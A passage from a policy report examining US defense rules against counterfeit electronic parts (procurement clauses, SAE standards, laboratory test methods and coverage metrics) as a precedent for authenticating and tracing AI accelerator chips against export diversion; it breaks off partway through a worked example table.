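# Counterfeit electronic parts regimes as a precedent for authenticating and tracing AI chips

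## What a counterfeit chip is, and why the defense record matters for AI chips

A counterfeit electronic part is one whose seller misrepresents its maker, type, grade, age or history. Even a genuine processor is counterfeit if someone pulls it off an old circuit board, cleans it up and sells it as new. Since about 2010, the US defense and aerospace industries have built purchasing rules, inspection standards, markings and certified factories to keep such parts out of aircraft, ships and missiles. Governments now have a related problem with AI accelerators, the processors that data centers use to train and run AI models. Officials want to know whether a given accelerator is real, where it came from and who has it. Defense buyers have been working on at least the first two questions for years.

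### From wafer to scrap, and back

The company that designs a chip often owns no factory. It sends its design to a foundry, a contract manufacturer that builds many copies of the circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The foundry tests the wafer and ships it to an assembly plant, where workers cut it into dies (pieces of silicon that carry one circuit each), seal the dies in packages and run a final test. Some dies fail, and the share that works is called the yield. The design company mostly has to rely on the factory to report the yield accurately, so a dishonest plant could make more chips than it reports.

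A typical chip can travel 25,000 miles across several continents during production, according to a Semiconductor Industry Association estimate repeated by Arizona State University. The finished part, with a part number and lot code printed on top, goes to an equipment maker directly or through a distributor. Authorized distributors have a contract with the original component manufacturer, the company that designs or makes the part and owns its trademark. Independent distributors, or brokers, have no such contract and buy on the open market.

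The equipment maker solders the chip to a board, the board runs for some years, and then somebody scraps it. *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* (Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, 2013) traces this path and notes that the United States properly recycled only 25 percent of its electronic waste in 2009. Some of the rest went to Shantou in southern China, and chips from there went back on sale as new. Thomas Sharpe, a parts distributor who toured the city in 2008, told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in November 2011 that he saw used components drying on a riverbank, women and children sorting them on the sidewalk, and bins of brand-name parts ready for processing (*The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense*, 2012).

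Buyers can avoid much of this risk by staying with the manufacturer and its authorized distributors, but the military often can't, because its weapons outlast the production of their parts. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing, said that a part may stay in production for 18 months while the weapon that needs it serves for 18 years or longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010) contrasts the F-15 fighter, which entered service in 1975, with commercial parts whose life cycle can be as short as two years. Military orders are too small to keep a production line open. Redesigning a board around a newer part usually costs more than finding a substitute for the old one, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan depleted the spares that the services had bought in advance.

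So the buyer goes to a broker, sometimes with very little choice. *Defense Supplier Base* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, describes an F-15 program that needed two spare parts when only two remained in the supply chain. Inspectors could not have cut one open to check whether it was real without leaving the program a part short.

Counterfeiters also copy new parts. DSIAC's *Combating Counterfeit Components in the DoD Supply Chain*, from an information center that serves the Defense Department, states that the vast majority of counterfeits imitate devices still in production. The Bureau of Industry and Security also found fakes of manufacturers' newest products. Obsolescence explains why the military buys from brokers, but AI accelerators aren't safe from counterfeiting just because they are new.

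### The seven types

SAE International, a standards body for aerospace and automotive engineering, publishes AS6171, a standard for testing suspect parts. *SAE AS6171* (Azarian, 2022), an overview by the chair of the committee behind the standard, lists the same seven types of counterfeit that Guin and colleagues set out in 2013.

A recycled part is a used chip that someone removes from old equipment and sells as new. In December 2009 an ice detector failed on a P-8A, the Navy's submarine-hunting version of the Boeing 737, because a part had fallen out of its socket. BAE Systems, which made the detector, found that this part and dozens of others from the same lot had been used before. Besides wear from earlier use, a recycled chip may have hidden damage from the heat and force used to remove it from the board.

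A remarked part has had its original printed label replaced with one showing a better grade, a different type or a later date. At the Senate hearing, John McCain read from a *Business Week* report on a trader in Guiyu, a scrap market outside Shantou, whose workers sanded the markings off used commercial chips and relabeled them as military. Military-grade parts tolerate harsher conditions and sell for more. Parts are often both recycled and remarked, as these were, and *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) attributes more than 80 percent of counterfeit incidents to the two types combined.

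Two more types of counterfeit come from the legitimate factory. Suppose a plant gets 1,000 good dies from an order, reports 900 to the design company and sells the other 100 on the side. Those 100 are overproduced parts. They come off the same line as the chips the customer paid for, but have often skipped some of the testing. An out-of-specification or defective part failed the manufacturer's tests and should have been destroyed or downgraded. If a worker steals a tray of rejects and a broker sells them as good, the buyer gets chips with the right name on them and an unknown chance of failure.

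Cloned parts are unauthorized copies of a design. The counterfeiter avoids the cost of development by either taking a genuine chip apart to recover its circuit or obtaining the plans, for instance from an employee with access to them.

A seller can forge documentation by copying a real certificate of conformance, the manufacturer's statement that a lot meets its specification, and shipping it with a different lot. Such certificates are hard to check for old parts because the manufacturer may no longer have the records. GAO reports a cruder case in which a supplier put a circuit from a personal computer into a package labeled as a $7,000 circuit for a missile guidance system.

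The last type is the tampered part, which somebody has altered to do something hidden, such as shutting down at a chosen moment or sending out secret information. AS6171 included this type before it had tests for it. Azarian wrote in 2022 that the tests would come in a later release.

Recycled chips, overproduced chips and factory rejects on this list can all contain silicon that really came from the named company's production line. A check that only establishes whether the company made the die will pass all of them. The false claim is about the chip's age, permission to make it, or its quality, so anyone proposing a check has to specify which claim it tests.

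### How the problem came to light

In June 2007 the Naval Air Systems Command, which equips and supports Navy aircraft, suspected that a growing number of bad parts was reaching its weapons. It asked the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that also administers US export controls, to investigate. The bureau surveyed 387 organizations: 83 manufacturers, 98 distributors and brokers, 32 circuit board assemblers, 121 defense contractors and 53 units of the Defense Department. Of these, 39 percent had encountered counterfeits between 2005 and 2008, and yearly incidents rose from 3,868 in 2005 to 9,356 in 2008.

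An incident in these counts could be one part or a thousand, and the counts include parts that were only suspected to be counterfeit, because many organizations could not afford the tests to be sure. Manufacturers reported 8,644 of the 9,356 incidents in 2008, or about 92 percent. They mostly hear about fakes of their own products somewhere on the market, so the total is weak evidence of how many fakes were inside weapons. GAO reports a rise from about 3,300 to over 8,000, which matches the manufacturers' count alone. The bureau also said that better detection and record-keeping might account for part of the growth.

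The survey's findings about behavior are more reliable. Buyers sometimes could not trace a part to its origin with certainty. Companies at every level did little testing because they assumed someone else in the supply chain had done it, but the survey answers did not support that assumption. Most of the Defense Department organizations surveyed had no policy for keeping counterfeits out.

GAO's March 2010 report mainly concluded that the Defense Department did not know how many counterfeit parts it had. The department had no common definition of "counterfeit." One supply center counted a part as counterfeit only if it misrepresented the trademark, while another also counted parts sold with false claims about quality and performance. The two main databases of deficient parts had no code for counterfeits, so users could record a suspicion only in free text. An Air Force official who searched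 one of them found 3 relevant entries among more than 94,000. A third database, the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), accepted reports of suspect parts, but companies were reluctant to file them, often because they feared the supplier would sue.

The Senate Armed Services Committee opened its own inquiry in March 2011. Its staff asked large contractors and some of their test laboratories for every case of suspected counterfeit parts they had found in 2009 and 2010. They reported about 1,800 cases and one million individual parts. AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012) lists three types of helicopter and four types of airplane among the affected equipment.

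The staff then traced about 100 of the cases back from buyer to seller. More than 70 percent of the trails led to China, and nearly all the others led to known resale points in Canada and the United Kingdom. The 70 percent figure covers only the traced cases, which were not a random sample, but press accounts such as Nextgov's *More than a million fake parts suspected in defense supply system* (2012) gave it without saying so. China also refused the investigators entry to the mainland, which limited what they could learn about the sellers there. Still, the evidence points clearly to China, since everyone from contractors to brokers named Shenzhen.

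One of the trails leads to the SH-60B, a Navy helicopter. Huajie Electronics in Shenzhen sold transistors to Pivotal Electronics, a British distributor, which sold them to E-Warehouse in California. In April 2008, E-Warehouse sold them to Thomson Broadcast in Massachusetts. Thomson later sent them as scrap, among 72 pounds of surplus stock, to Technology Conservation Group, a company that recycles electronics and sells parts. The packaging looked original, so Technology Conservation Group sold the transistors as new to Texas Spectrum Electronics in July 2010. Texas Spectrum put them into filters for Raytheon, which installed the filters in three night-vision and targeting units. One of the units went to the USS Gridley in the Pacific. A failed filter could disable the unit, and the Navy said the helicopter could not carry out surface attacks with its Hellfire missiles without a working unit.

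Fairchild Semiconductor, whose name was on the transistors, told the committee it did not believe they were Fairchild devices. A laboratory working for another prospective buyer had already flagged parts from the same lot and warned Technology Conservation Group, which did not pass the warning on to Texas Spectrum. Raytheon learned of the problem from the Senate investigators, who had to trace the parts by asking one seller after another where it had bought them.

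The Senate Armed Services Committee published its conclusions in May 2012 in *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain*. The report blamed the defense industry's reliance on unvetted independent distributors, according to Stars and Stripes (2012). Congress had already ordered new purchasing rules in Section 818 of the defense bill that President Obama signed in December 2011.

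### AI accelerators and the four questions

The main worry with AI accelerators is diversion, in which genuine chips reach users or countries to which their sale is not permitted. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to keep adversaries from developing advanced AI capabilities, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, finds that large-scale smuggling undermines those controls. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may include in this year's defense bill, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip. An international agreement to limit AI computing power would also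 require a way to detect diversion, and its parties would need to know how many chips exist.

"Is this chip all right?" therefore breaks up into four separate questions:

1. Authentication: is the chip what its seller or holder says it is, and does it come from the maker named on it?
2. Traceability: through whose hands has it passed since the factory?
3. Production accounting: does the number of chips made equal the number registered, sold or destroyed?
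4. Custody: who holds the chip now, and where?

Defense buyers care most about authentication. They rely on traceability because testing is slow and expensive, and they need production accounting when they don't trust the factory. Custody is rarely an issue when the buyer already has the part and can test it.

Export officials usually care most about custody, which an authenticity test doesn't establish. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer with smuggling at least $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the group used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. If the charges are true, an Nvidia chip taken from one of those servers would still pass an authenticity test, just as it would have in an American warehouse, because Nvidia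 made it. The result wouldn't show which companies handled the chip on the way, whether the factory's other chips are all accounted for, or who will be running the chip next week. The test could have exposed only one part of the alleged scheme, the fake equipment that the inspector saw.

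## Choosing who may sell: the defense purchasing rules

Section 818 of the defense authorization act for 2012 ordered the Defense Department to define a counterfeit part, make contractors detect and report counterfeits, steer their purchases toward safe sellers, and stop reimbursing them for counterfeits and the repairs that follow. It also called for companies that report counterfeits to be protected from civil lawsuits.

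The department carries out these orders through the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its rulebook for contracts. Clause 252.246-7007 (the system clause) requires large contractors to run a system to detect and avoid counterfeits. Clause 252.246-7008 (the sources clause) specifies where all contractors may buy.

The department first had to settle what counted as counterfeit, because its own offices disagreed. The final rule that introduced the system clause, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2014), defines a counterfeit electronic part as an unlawful or unauthorized reproduction, substitution or alteration that someone has knowingly misrepresented as authentic and unmodified. This includes used parts sold as new and parts with a false grade, serial number, lot number or date code. Companies complained that an earlier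 draft would have made even a new part from its real maker a counterfeit if it failed an acceptance test, so the department added a requirement of intent. One commenter wanted the definition to name overruns. The final text doesn't, though an overproduced chip would seem to qualify as an "unauthorized reproduction."

### What large contractors must have in place

The DFARS clause *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), which is the system clause in its current wording, requires policies and procedures in at least twelve areas:

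1. training staff;
2. inspecting and testing parts, with criteria for accepting and rejecting them;
3. stopping counterfeits from spreading;
4. tracking parts from the original manufacturer to the government's acceptance of the product;
5. buying from the sources that clause 7008 permits;
6. reporting and quarantining counterfeit and suspect parts;
7. identifying suspect parts and quickly establishing whether they are counterfeit;
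8. designing, running and maintaining the detection system;
9. passing the requirements down to subcontractors;
10. keeping up with counterfeiting trends;
11. screening GIDEP reports and other credible warnings;
12. controlling obsolete parts, so that authentic ones stay available for as long as the product is in use.

Congress wrote the first nine of these into Section 818, and the department added the last three after public comments.

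Contractors don't have to test everything. They choose tests by weighing how likely a part is to be counterfeit, how likely the test is to catch it, and how much harm an installed fake could do. The clause has no formula for this. For example, if 1 in 100 parts from a seller is fake and a test catches 80 percent of fakes, about 2 parts in 1,000 will be fakes that pass. That rate may be tolerable in an office printer but not in a flight computer, where a fake could do more harm.

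A contractor that suspects that a part is counterfeit must report it to GIDEP and to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. It may not return the part to the seller, who could offer it to another buyer, unless the part turns out to be authentic.

The system clause directly binds only contractors under the Cost Accounting Standards, federal rules on how large contractors measure and charge their costs. Small businesses are exempt from these standards, and under DFARS's *Contract clauses* contracting officers leave the system clause out of contracts reserved for small firms. The clause also doesn't directly bind most companies that sell the government only commercial products. But contractors that are bound must include its requirements in their subcontracts for electronic parts and assemblies, at every level of the supply chain. A small distributor that sells a chip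 to one of the Navy's large contractors therefore has to meet requirements that wouldn't apply if it sold the same chip directly to the Navy.

The reach of the clause therefore depends on an accounting threshold. If the government raises the contract value at which the Cost Accounting Standards begin to apply, some prime contractors will no longer have to run a detection system, and neither will their subcontractors. Such a change would not affect the sources clause, which doesn't depend on the standards.

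The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors for the department, checks a contractor's system for detecting counterfeit parts when it reviews the contractor's purchasing. If the detection system is inadequate, the contracting officer can disapprove the contractor's whole purchasing system, withhold payments, or both.

### Where a contractor may buy

The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2015) proposed the sources clause to cover the companies that the system clause had missed. The department reasoned that Congress had limited the detection systems to large contractors but had applied the rules on sellers to everyone. The clause therefore goes into small-business contracts and commercial purchases too. In its current form it sets this order:

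1. If the part is in production, or if authorized sellers have it in stock, the contractor buys from the original manufacturer, an authorized supplier, or a supplier that gets such parts only from those two.
2. If the part is out of production and none of those sellers has it, the contractor may use a "contractor-approved supplier." This is a seller that has no contract with the manufacturer but that the contractor has judged trustworthy. The contractor must apply established industry standards when it approves the seller, take responsibility for the parts being authentic, and let the government audit its choice.
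3. If no such seller has the part either, the contractor may buy elsewhere. It must then promptly notify the contracting officer in writing, see to it that the part goes through inspection, testing and authentication, and show the government the records on request.

The duties to notify and test also apply when a subcontractor refuses to accept the clause, or when the contractor can't confirm that a part is new and has not been mixed with used, refurbished or returned stock. The second condition will cover many purchases from brokers, including approved ones.

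As the clause is worded, the approved-supplier route is open only for parts that are out of production. A contractor that goes to a broker because a current chip is in short supply therefore has to notify and test. Buyers of new AI accelerators would be in this position during a shortage.

"Authorized" also has a narrow meaning in the defense rules. The Department of Defense's 2015 proposal distinguished an authorized dealer, which has a contract with the manufacturer, from an authorized reseller, which may get its parts from a dealer, an aftermarket manufacturer or an independent distributor. An AI chip company's list of approved resellers would not meet the defense standard unless those resellers also had to buy from the company or its dealers.

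A contractor that is neither the manufacturer nor an authorized supplier must also be able to trace each part from the original manufacturer to the government's acceptance. If the record has a gap, the contractor must test the part instead. Parts that contractors draw from government stock need the same checks, but the government bears the cost of any fakes among them and replaces them free.

These rules protect a buyer who wants a genuine chip. They do little to stop diversion, because a smuggler can buy a traceable, authentic part from an authorized distributor. To prevent that, the seller would have to check the buyer, which the sources clause does not require.

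### The standards behind the clauses

Neither clause requires a particular industry standard. The sources clause calls for contractors to use established standards, "such as the DoD-adopted standards," when approving suppliers. SAE International publishes separate standards for companies that buy parts and build equipment (AS5553), independent distributors (AS6081), and authorized distributors (AS6496).

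AS5553 centers on a written control plan. Companies that commented on the 2014 rule said the standard addresses parts management, supplier management, procurement, inspection and testing, and the response to a suspect part. In practice, a plan covers the following.

Long before it needs a broker, the company tracks which of its parts are nearing the end of production and decides whether to buy a lifetime supply, find a substitute or redesign the board. It keeps a register of approved suppliers, with the scope of each approval, and assesses the risk of any seller that isn't the manufacturer or an authorized distributor. Its purchase orders require the seller to provide a record tracing the part back to the manufacturer, perform any specified tests and impose the same requirements on its own suppliers.

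The plan sets out how rigorously to check arriving parts, depending on who sold them and how they will be used. It also covers fakes found later, on the assembly line or in equipment already in service. Staff must isolate suspect parts and report them to customers, government databases and, where appropriate, criminal investigators. The plan also deals with the company's own surplus and rejected parts, because these can return to the market, as the Navy helicopter's transistors did.

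Under AS6081, independent distributors must vet their sources and inspect and test what they buy. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for the services, was using the standard to qualify distributors by the time of the 2014 rule. Authorized distributors buy from the manufacturer, so their standard, AS6496, focuses more on keeping counterfeits out of their stock. Customer returns are the obvious risk, because a customer can keep the genuine part and send back a fake.

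Many commenters wanted the Department of Defense to require AS5553, and one proposed that contractors certify their own compliance and be considered acceptable until someone showed otherwise. The department declined to mandate any standard because the standards kept changing and differed from one another. It had a point about the definitions, but its refusal leaves contractors to guess what a reviewer will accept.

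### Who pays for a fake

Under DFARS 231.205-71, the costs of counterfeit parts and of the rework to remove them are "unallowable" by default. This means the contractor can't charge them to the government under a contract that reimburses costs, or include them when it negotiates a price based on costs.

The 2014 version excused a contractor only if three conditions were met: the department had reviewed and approved the contractor's detection system, the government had supplied the counterfeit part, and the contractor gave notice within 60 days of learning of the problem. Companies asked for an easier test, such as an exemption for parts bought from the original manufacturer, but the department answered that Congress had deliberately required all three conditions. A contractor could therefore follow every rule on where to buy, catch the counterfeit itself and report it the next day, and still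 have to pay for everything because the government had not supplied the part.

Congress loosened this rule in the defense act for 2016. Parts that the contractor bought in line with the sources clause now also satisfy the second condition. The contractor still needs the approved system and must notify both the contracting officer and GIDEP within 60 days. The change gives companies a financial reason to follow the buying order and report what they find, which the original rule largely failed to do.

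A contractor that has to bear the cost can try to recover it from the company that sold it the part. One commenter on the 2014 rule said the Senate committee had assumed this would happen, and thought the assumption unrealistic. It is hard to collect from a small broker that bought the part from another broker in Shenzhen.

### One purchase, start to finish

Suppose a large contractor is repairing radars and needs 40 signal processors that went out of production in 2011. Its buyer asks the original manufacturer, any company licensed to keep making the part, and the authorized distributors, but none has it. The buyer also can't find a supplier whose stock comes only from those sources. One broker offers 60 pieces at $300 each.

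The buyer first has to ask whether the contractor needs this chip at all. A substitute part or a redesigned board may be worth the expense to avoid the risk, especially if a failure could bring down an aircraft. In this case, the engineers decide a redesign would take too long.

If the broker is on the contractor's approved list, or can get onto it by showing that it follows AS6081, the contractor can buy the chips under the second step of the sources clause and is then responsible for them. If the broker can't qualify, the contractor may still buy from it, but must notify the contracting officer and take responsibility for testing the chips.

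Approval may save less work than it seems to. For example, an approved broker might offer chips that it says are unused surplus from an equipment maker that has since closed, with an invoice but no documents from the manufacturer. The contractor can't trace the chips to the factory or confirm that they weren't mixed with used ones, so it still has to give notice and test them.

The chips go to a laboratory for testing. If they pass, the contractor files the results and installs 40 of them. The tests reduce the chance that the chips are fake, but the years before the broker's invoice are still missing from the chips' record.

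If the laboratory finds signs of an older marking under the printed label, the contractor quarantines all 60 chips and reports them to the contracting officer and GIDEP. It can't return them for a refund while they remain suspect. It has lost $18,000, or much more if it had already installed the chips and has to take finished boards apart. It can claim these costs if it has an approved detection system, followed the sources clause when it bought the chips, and reported them within 60 days. If it never told the contracting officer about the gap in the chips' history, it has broken the sources clause and will probably have to pay the costs itself.

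### The objections

Fifty respondents commented on the proposal that became the 2014 rule, and cost was a frequent complaint. Some companies said the proposal amounted to strict liability, because every fake would count as a failure no matter how hard the contractor had tried. The department rewrote the rule to let contractors match their checks to the risk, and said parts from authorized sources generally need no extra testing. But it kept what it called a zero-tolerance policy for parts critical to a mission or human safety.

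The Department of Defense estimated that the system clause would add 80 hours of paperwork a year across the whole industry. That figure is hard to take as a measure of the burden. It covers the information companies submit for purchasing reviews but leaves out training, testing and tracing, where most of the money would go.

One commenter doubted that the government could enforce the rule. The department expected to do about 90 purchasing reviews a year, and there were some 1,200 contractors, so a first round would take more than 13 years. The department didn't dispute the arithmetic, but replied that not every contractor needs a complete review and that the agency adjusts its priorities to the risk. Most contractors could thus expect to go years without an inspector looking at their detection systems, and the cost rule probably did more than the reviews to keep them careful.

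The Department of Defense's case is weakest on small suppliers. Several respondents warned that subcontractors would face substantial overheads or lose business because they couldn't afford the checks. The department answered in 2014 that most firms selling electronic parts already had programs against counterfeits. That answer is hard to reconcile with the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey, which had found little testing four years earlier. When the department proposed the sources clause in 2015, it estimated that the clause would cover about 33,000 small firms and accepted that the economic impact might be significant. It said it had found no cheaper alternative that would satisfy the law.

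The department had a better answer to objections about commercial products. Companies argued that nobody should question a standard product bought directly from its maker, and that some suppliers would leave the defense market if they had to accept special terms. The department pointed to studies in which a large share of proven counterfeits had started out as commercial purchases. Electronic parts are generally commercial products and often inexpensive, so exempting commercial or low-value orders would have defeated much of the rule's purpose. The sources clause also addresses both complaints. Contractors don't have to impose it on original manufacturers, and if another subcontractor refuses it, the contractor can still buy from that company by giving notice and testing the parts.

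Many commenters urged the Defense Department to require a unique identifier on every electronic part. The department declined to require one for counterfeit control, preferring to prescribe the result and leave the method open, but it noted that a separate clause already required unique identification for items costing $5,000 or more. The registry for those items records what each one is, how and when the government acquired it, and whether the government or a contractor has custody. Most chips cost far less than $5,000, but a data-center GPU meets the threshold. The registry may be a more useful model for AI accelerators than the counterfeit clauses, although it covers only what the department buys and depends on whoever holds each item to keep its record accurate.

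### The rules in 2026

The Trump administration has been rewriting federal purchasing rules to remove whatever neither the law nor sound procurement requires. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began applying its revisions before finishing the formal rulemaking. It did so through class deviations, which tell contracting officers to use new text in place of the published regulation. The Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* lists dozens of them, issued from December 2025 onward.

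The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, in effect since February 1, 2026, keeps both counterfeit clauses, with the same numbers and January 2023 dates. It also keeps all twelve areas of the system clause and the order of permitted sources. The department probably kept them because Section 818 requires them by statute, so it couldn't drop them without Congress. Both the policy text and the system clause still refer to 231.205-71 for the treatment of costs, although a separate December 2025 deviation covers the part of the rulebook that contains it.

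The deviation stays in force until the department withdraws it or writes it into the permanent regulations. The wider overhaul has meanwhile moved into formal rulemaking. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports four proposed rules on subjects including competition, acquisition planning and contract terminations.

A newer rule relies much more on the seller's word. Starting on December 23, 2027, Section 5949 of the defense authorization act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from certain companies with ties to foreign governments of concern. The law names the Chinese chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. In February 2026 the FAR Council (2026), which writes government-wide purchasing rules, proposed how to apply the ban.

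Before bidding, a company would make a "reasonable inquiry" into the chips in its products. It could search its suppliers' websites, use commercial tools for tracing supply chains, and consult a list of banned companies that the Commerce Department will host. If it still couldn't tell whether its products contained banned chips, it would ask its suppliers to make their own inquiries. It would then certify that its products contain no banned chips, or disclose any it had found so that the government could consider an exception or a waiver. A contractor that discovered a banned chip after winning the contract would have 72 hours to report it, although the law allows up to 60 days. Companies that report are generally protected from civil liability, but those that built the product themselves must also make a documented effort to find and remove the chips.

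The FAR Council considered requiring a hardware bill of materials, a list of the components in each product that an official could compare with the seller's certificate. It decided against this for now because few electronics companies use such lists and the cost would be high. Even without the lists, it estimates that the rule would cost about $1.86 billion over ten years, and companies would pay nearly all of it. It expects 45,900 prime contractors and 229,500 suppliers to make inquiries, at an average cost of about $1,100 for a prime contractor in the first year and $380 for a supplier.

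Section 5949 is in one respect a closer precedent for AI chips than Section 818. The chips it bans are genuine, so a test for counterfeits wouldn't identify them, and officials depend on what companies know and will disclose about where the chips came from. The council argues that the consequences of a false certificate will deter cheating, which is plausible for a company that wants to keep selling to the government. But $380 doesn't buy much of an investigation, and a supplier can sign a false certificate in good faith if its own supplier gave it a wrong answer.

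## Inspecting and testing a chip of unknown origin

A buyer who can't trace a chip to its factory usually has to send it to a laboratory. SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016), which laboratories often follow in defense work, treats testing as a fallback for buyers who can't find an authorized source, redesign the equipment or get someone to build an equivalent part. Testing can find evidence that a chip is counterfeit, but the standard states that "No amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic," because only an unbroken record of custody back to the manufacturer could do that.

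AS6171 has a main document and numbered parts. AS6171/1 explains how to measure what a test plan covers, and AS6171/2 to AS6171/11 each describe a family of test methods. Laboratories need accreditation from an outside body, which checks their staff training, equipment and reporting.

### From a risk score to a test plan

The defense purchasing rules let contractors match their tests to the risk, and AS6171 provides a way to score that risk. An engineer at the company that will use the part adds up scores for the harm if the product fails, the effect on the product if the part stops working, and the chance that the seller will deliver a fake. CALCE's *Counterfeit Mitigation* (2017), a presentation from an electronics reliability center at the University of Maryland, gives the scale for harm. A product gets 10 points if its failure would only require an unplanned repair, and 70 if failure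 could kill someone or destroy an aircraft. The engineer then adjusts the total for factors such as backup systems, the part's complexity, its scarcity and earlier reports of fakes.

| Total score | Risk tier | Target confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–70 | Very low | 35% |
| 71–110 | Low | 50% |
| 111–150 | Moderate | 65% |
| 151–170 | High | 80% |
| Over 170 | Critical | 90% |

The target confidence is how likely the tests should be to find a given sign of counterfeiting if it is there.

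For the 60 radar processors that the contractor in the previous section bought from a broker, the engineer might give 50 points for the radar, 50 for the processor's role in it, 45 for the broker and 10 because the part is obsolete. These invented scores total 155, which puts the chips in the high tier. A backup radar might lower the total enough to move them to the moderate tier.

Adding the scores is a crude way to combine them. Buying from a better seller should matter far more for a missile than for an office printer, but it lowers the total by the same number of points in both cases. Engineers do at least have to write down their assumptions to assign the scores.

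If the customer supplies no score, the laboratory must run at least the moderate tier's tests, according to PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist from a company that accredits laboratories. The laboratory starts with the tests that are cheap, easy and effective. It must inspect the outside of the chips even if the customer didn't order an inspection. If it finds a suspect part, it stops testing and tells the customer, who can reject the lot or pay for further tests, perhaps on every chip.

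### What each test shows

The first step is visual inspection, which doesn't damage the chips. An inspector looks over every chip in the lot, then examines a sample under a microscope. Grounds for suspicion include sanding marks, traces of an older label under the new one, dented or freshly tinned leads, several date codes in what should be a single lot, and mistakes on the packaging or paperwork.

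Counterfeiters who sand off a chip's label often cover the scratches with a new black coating. The inspector therefore wipes the printing with a mild solvent to see whether it comes off, and applies a stronger one to see whether the surface dissolves. CALCE counts these tests as destructive, and the laboratory needs only three chips from a large lot to run them.

X-ray fluorescence identifies the metals in the plating on a chip's pins and measures the plating's thickness. The laboratory aims X-rays at a pin, and the atoms there emit X-rays at energies that differ by element. This shows whether the plating is pure tin or a mixture of tin and lead. If the manufacturer specified tin-lead and the instrument finds only tin, somebody may have replated the chip, or it may be a cheaper version with a false label. The chip remains usable after the test.

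X-ray imaging shows the metal frame that holds the die inside a sealed package, the fine bond wires that connect the die to the leads, and often the outline of the die. A technician who compares images of chips from the same lot can quickly pick out one with different wiring or no die. The images don't show the circuit clearly enough to establish who made the chip. X-rays don't harm most chips, but some are sensitive to radiation, so the customer should tell the laboratory the highest dose the chips can tolerate.

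In acoustic microscopy, a technician puts the chip in water and scans it with ultrasound, which reflects strongly from air gaps. The scan shows where the plastic has separated from the die or the frame, which can happen when someone heats a chip to remove it from a board. A surface scan may also reveal an old marking under a coating. The test normally leaves the chip intact.

To see the die, the laboratory has to open the package, usually by dissolving the plastic with acid or cutting the lid off a metal or ceramic case. The inspector can then read the maker's logo and part number on the silicon, compare the die with a genuine one, and pull on the bond wires to measure their strength. This gives much better evidence of who made the die than anything visible from outside. Opening the package destroys the chip, so the laboratory opens only three from a large lot.

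SAE International's *AS6171/7 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Electrical Test Methods* (2016) sets out electrical tests that vary widely in depth. The simplest is a curve trace, which applies a changing voltage to pairs of pins and plots the current. It will usually expose a dead chip or one of the wrong type. Fuller tests measure leakage currents and switching speeds against the manufacturer's limits, or run the chip through its functions and check the output. Testing at extreme temperatures can catch a commercial chip that is labeled as military grade and works well at room temperature. In burn-in, the laboratory runs chips hot for a long period so that weak ones fail, which also uses up some of the life of the good ones.

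The remaining methods are more specialized. Raman and infrared spectroscopy identify the materials in the package by how they scatter or absorb light. Thermogravimetric analysis heats a small sample and records how its weight changes. In design recovery, the laboratory photographs the die's circuitry, stripping away layers where necessary, and compares the layout with the genuine design. The work can range from a comparison by eye to a reconstruction of the whole circuit. Design recovery is probably the best way to detect a good clone, but it is slow and destroys the chip.

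Almost all of these results can be interpreted only by comparing them with a reference. PJLA's checklist requires the laboratory to state whether it compared the parts with an authentic sample, with the published specifications or only with others in the same lot. Consistency within a lot is weak evidence, because 60 fakes from one workshop may match one another very well.

Genuine chips also vary. CALCE counted the product-change notices that Altera, a maker of programmable chips, sent customers between 1996 and 2014, including 37 about new assembly or test sites, 35 about new wafer factories and 21 about the plastic molding compound. A laboratory with only one old sample for comparison could easily mistake such a change for a sign of counterfeiting. This should be less of a problem for AI accelerators, since their makers are still in business and could supply current samples and records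 of changes.

The laboratory then has to interpret its findings. A wrong die can be enough to show that a chip is counterfeit, while several weaker signs may still be inconclusive. If the chips pass, the laboratory certifies only that they passed the required tests and that it found no evidence of counterfeiting in those tests.

### Measuring what a test plan covers

Azarian puts the number of counterfeit defects in AS6171/1 at 69. These are observable signs, such as ghost markings or a broken bond wire, and no test finds all of them. SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) requires four results for each test plan, and the customer receives them with the test report:

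- Counterfeit defect coverage (CDC) is the average confidence of detection across all the defects that apply to the type of part.
- Counterfeit type coverage (CTC) estimates how well the plan detects each type of counterfeit, such as recycled or cloned parts.
- Not-covered defects are those that no test in the plan can find.
- Under-covered defects are those that the plan may find, but with less confidence than the risk tier's target.

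The calculation follows a method that Ujjwal Guin, Daniel DiMase and Mohammad Tehranipoor published in 2014. Each test has a confidence p of finding a given defect. A defect gets through only if every test misses it, so the combined confidence c is:

c = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The published method then averages c over all the defects, weighting each one by its frequency f among known counterfeits:

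CDC = (f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₘcₘ) / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

CALCE describes the standard's version as a plain average, which is the same formula with equal weights.

Here is an invented example with three tests and five defects:

| Defect | Visual inspection | X-ray imaging | Basic electrical test | Combined |
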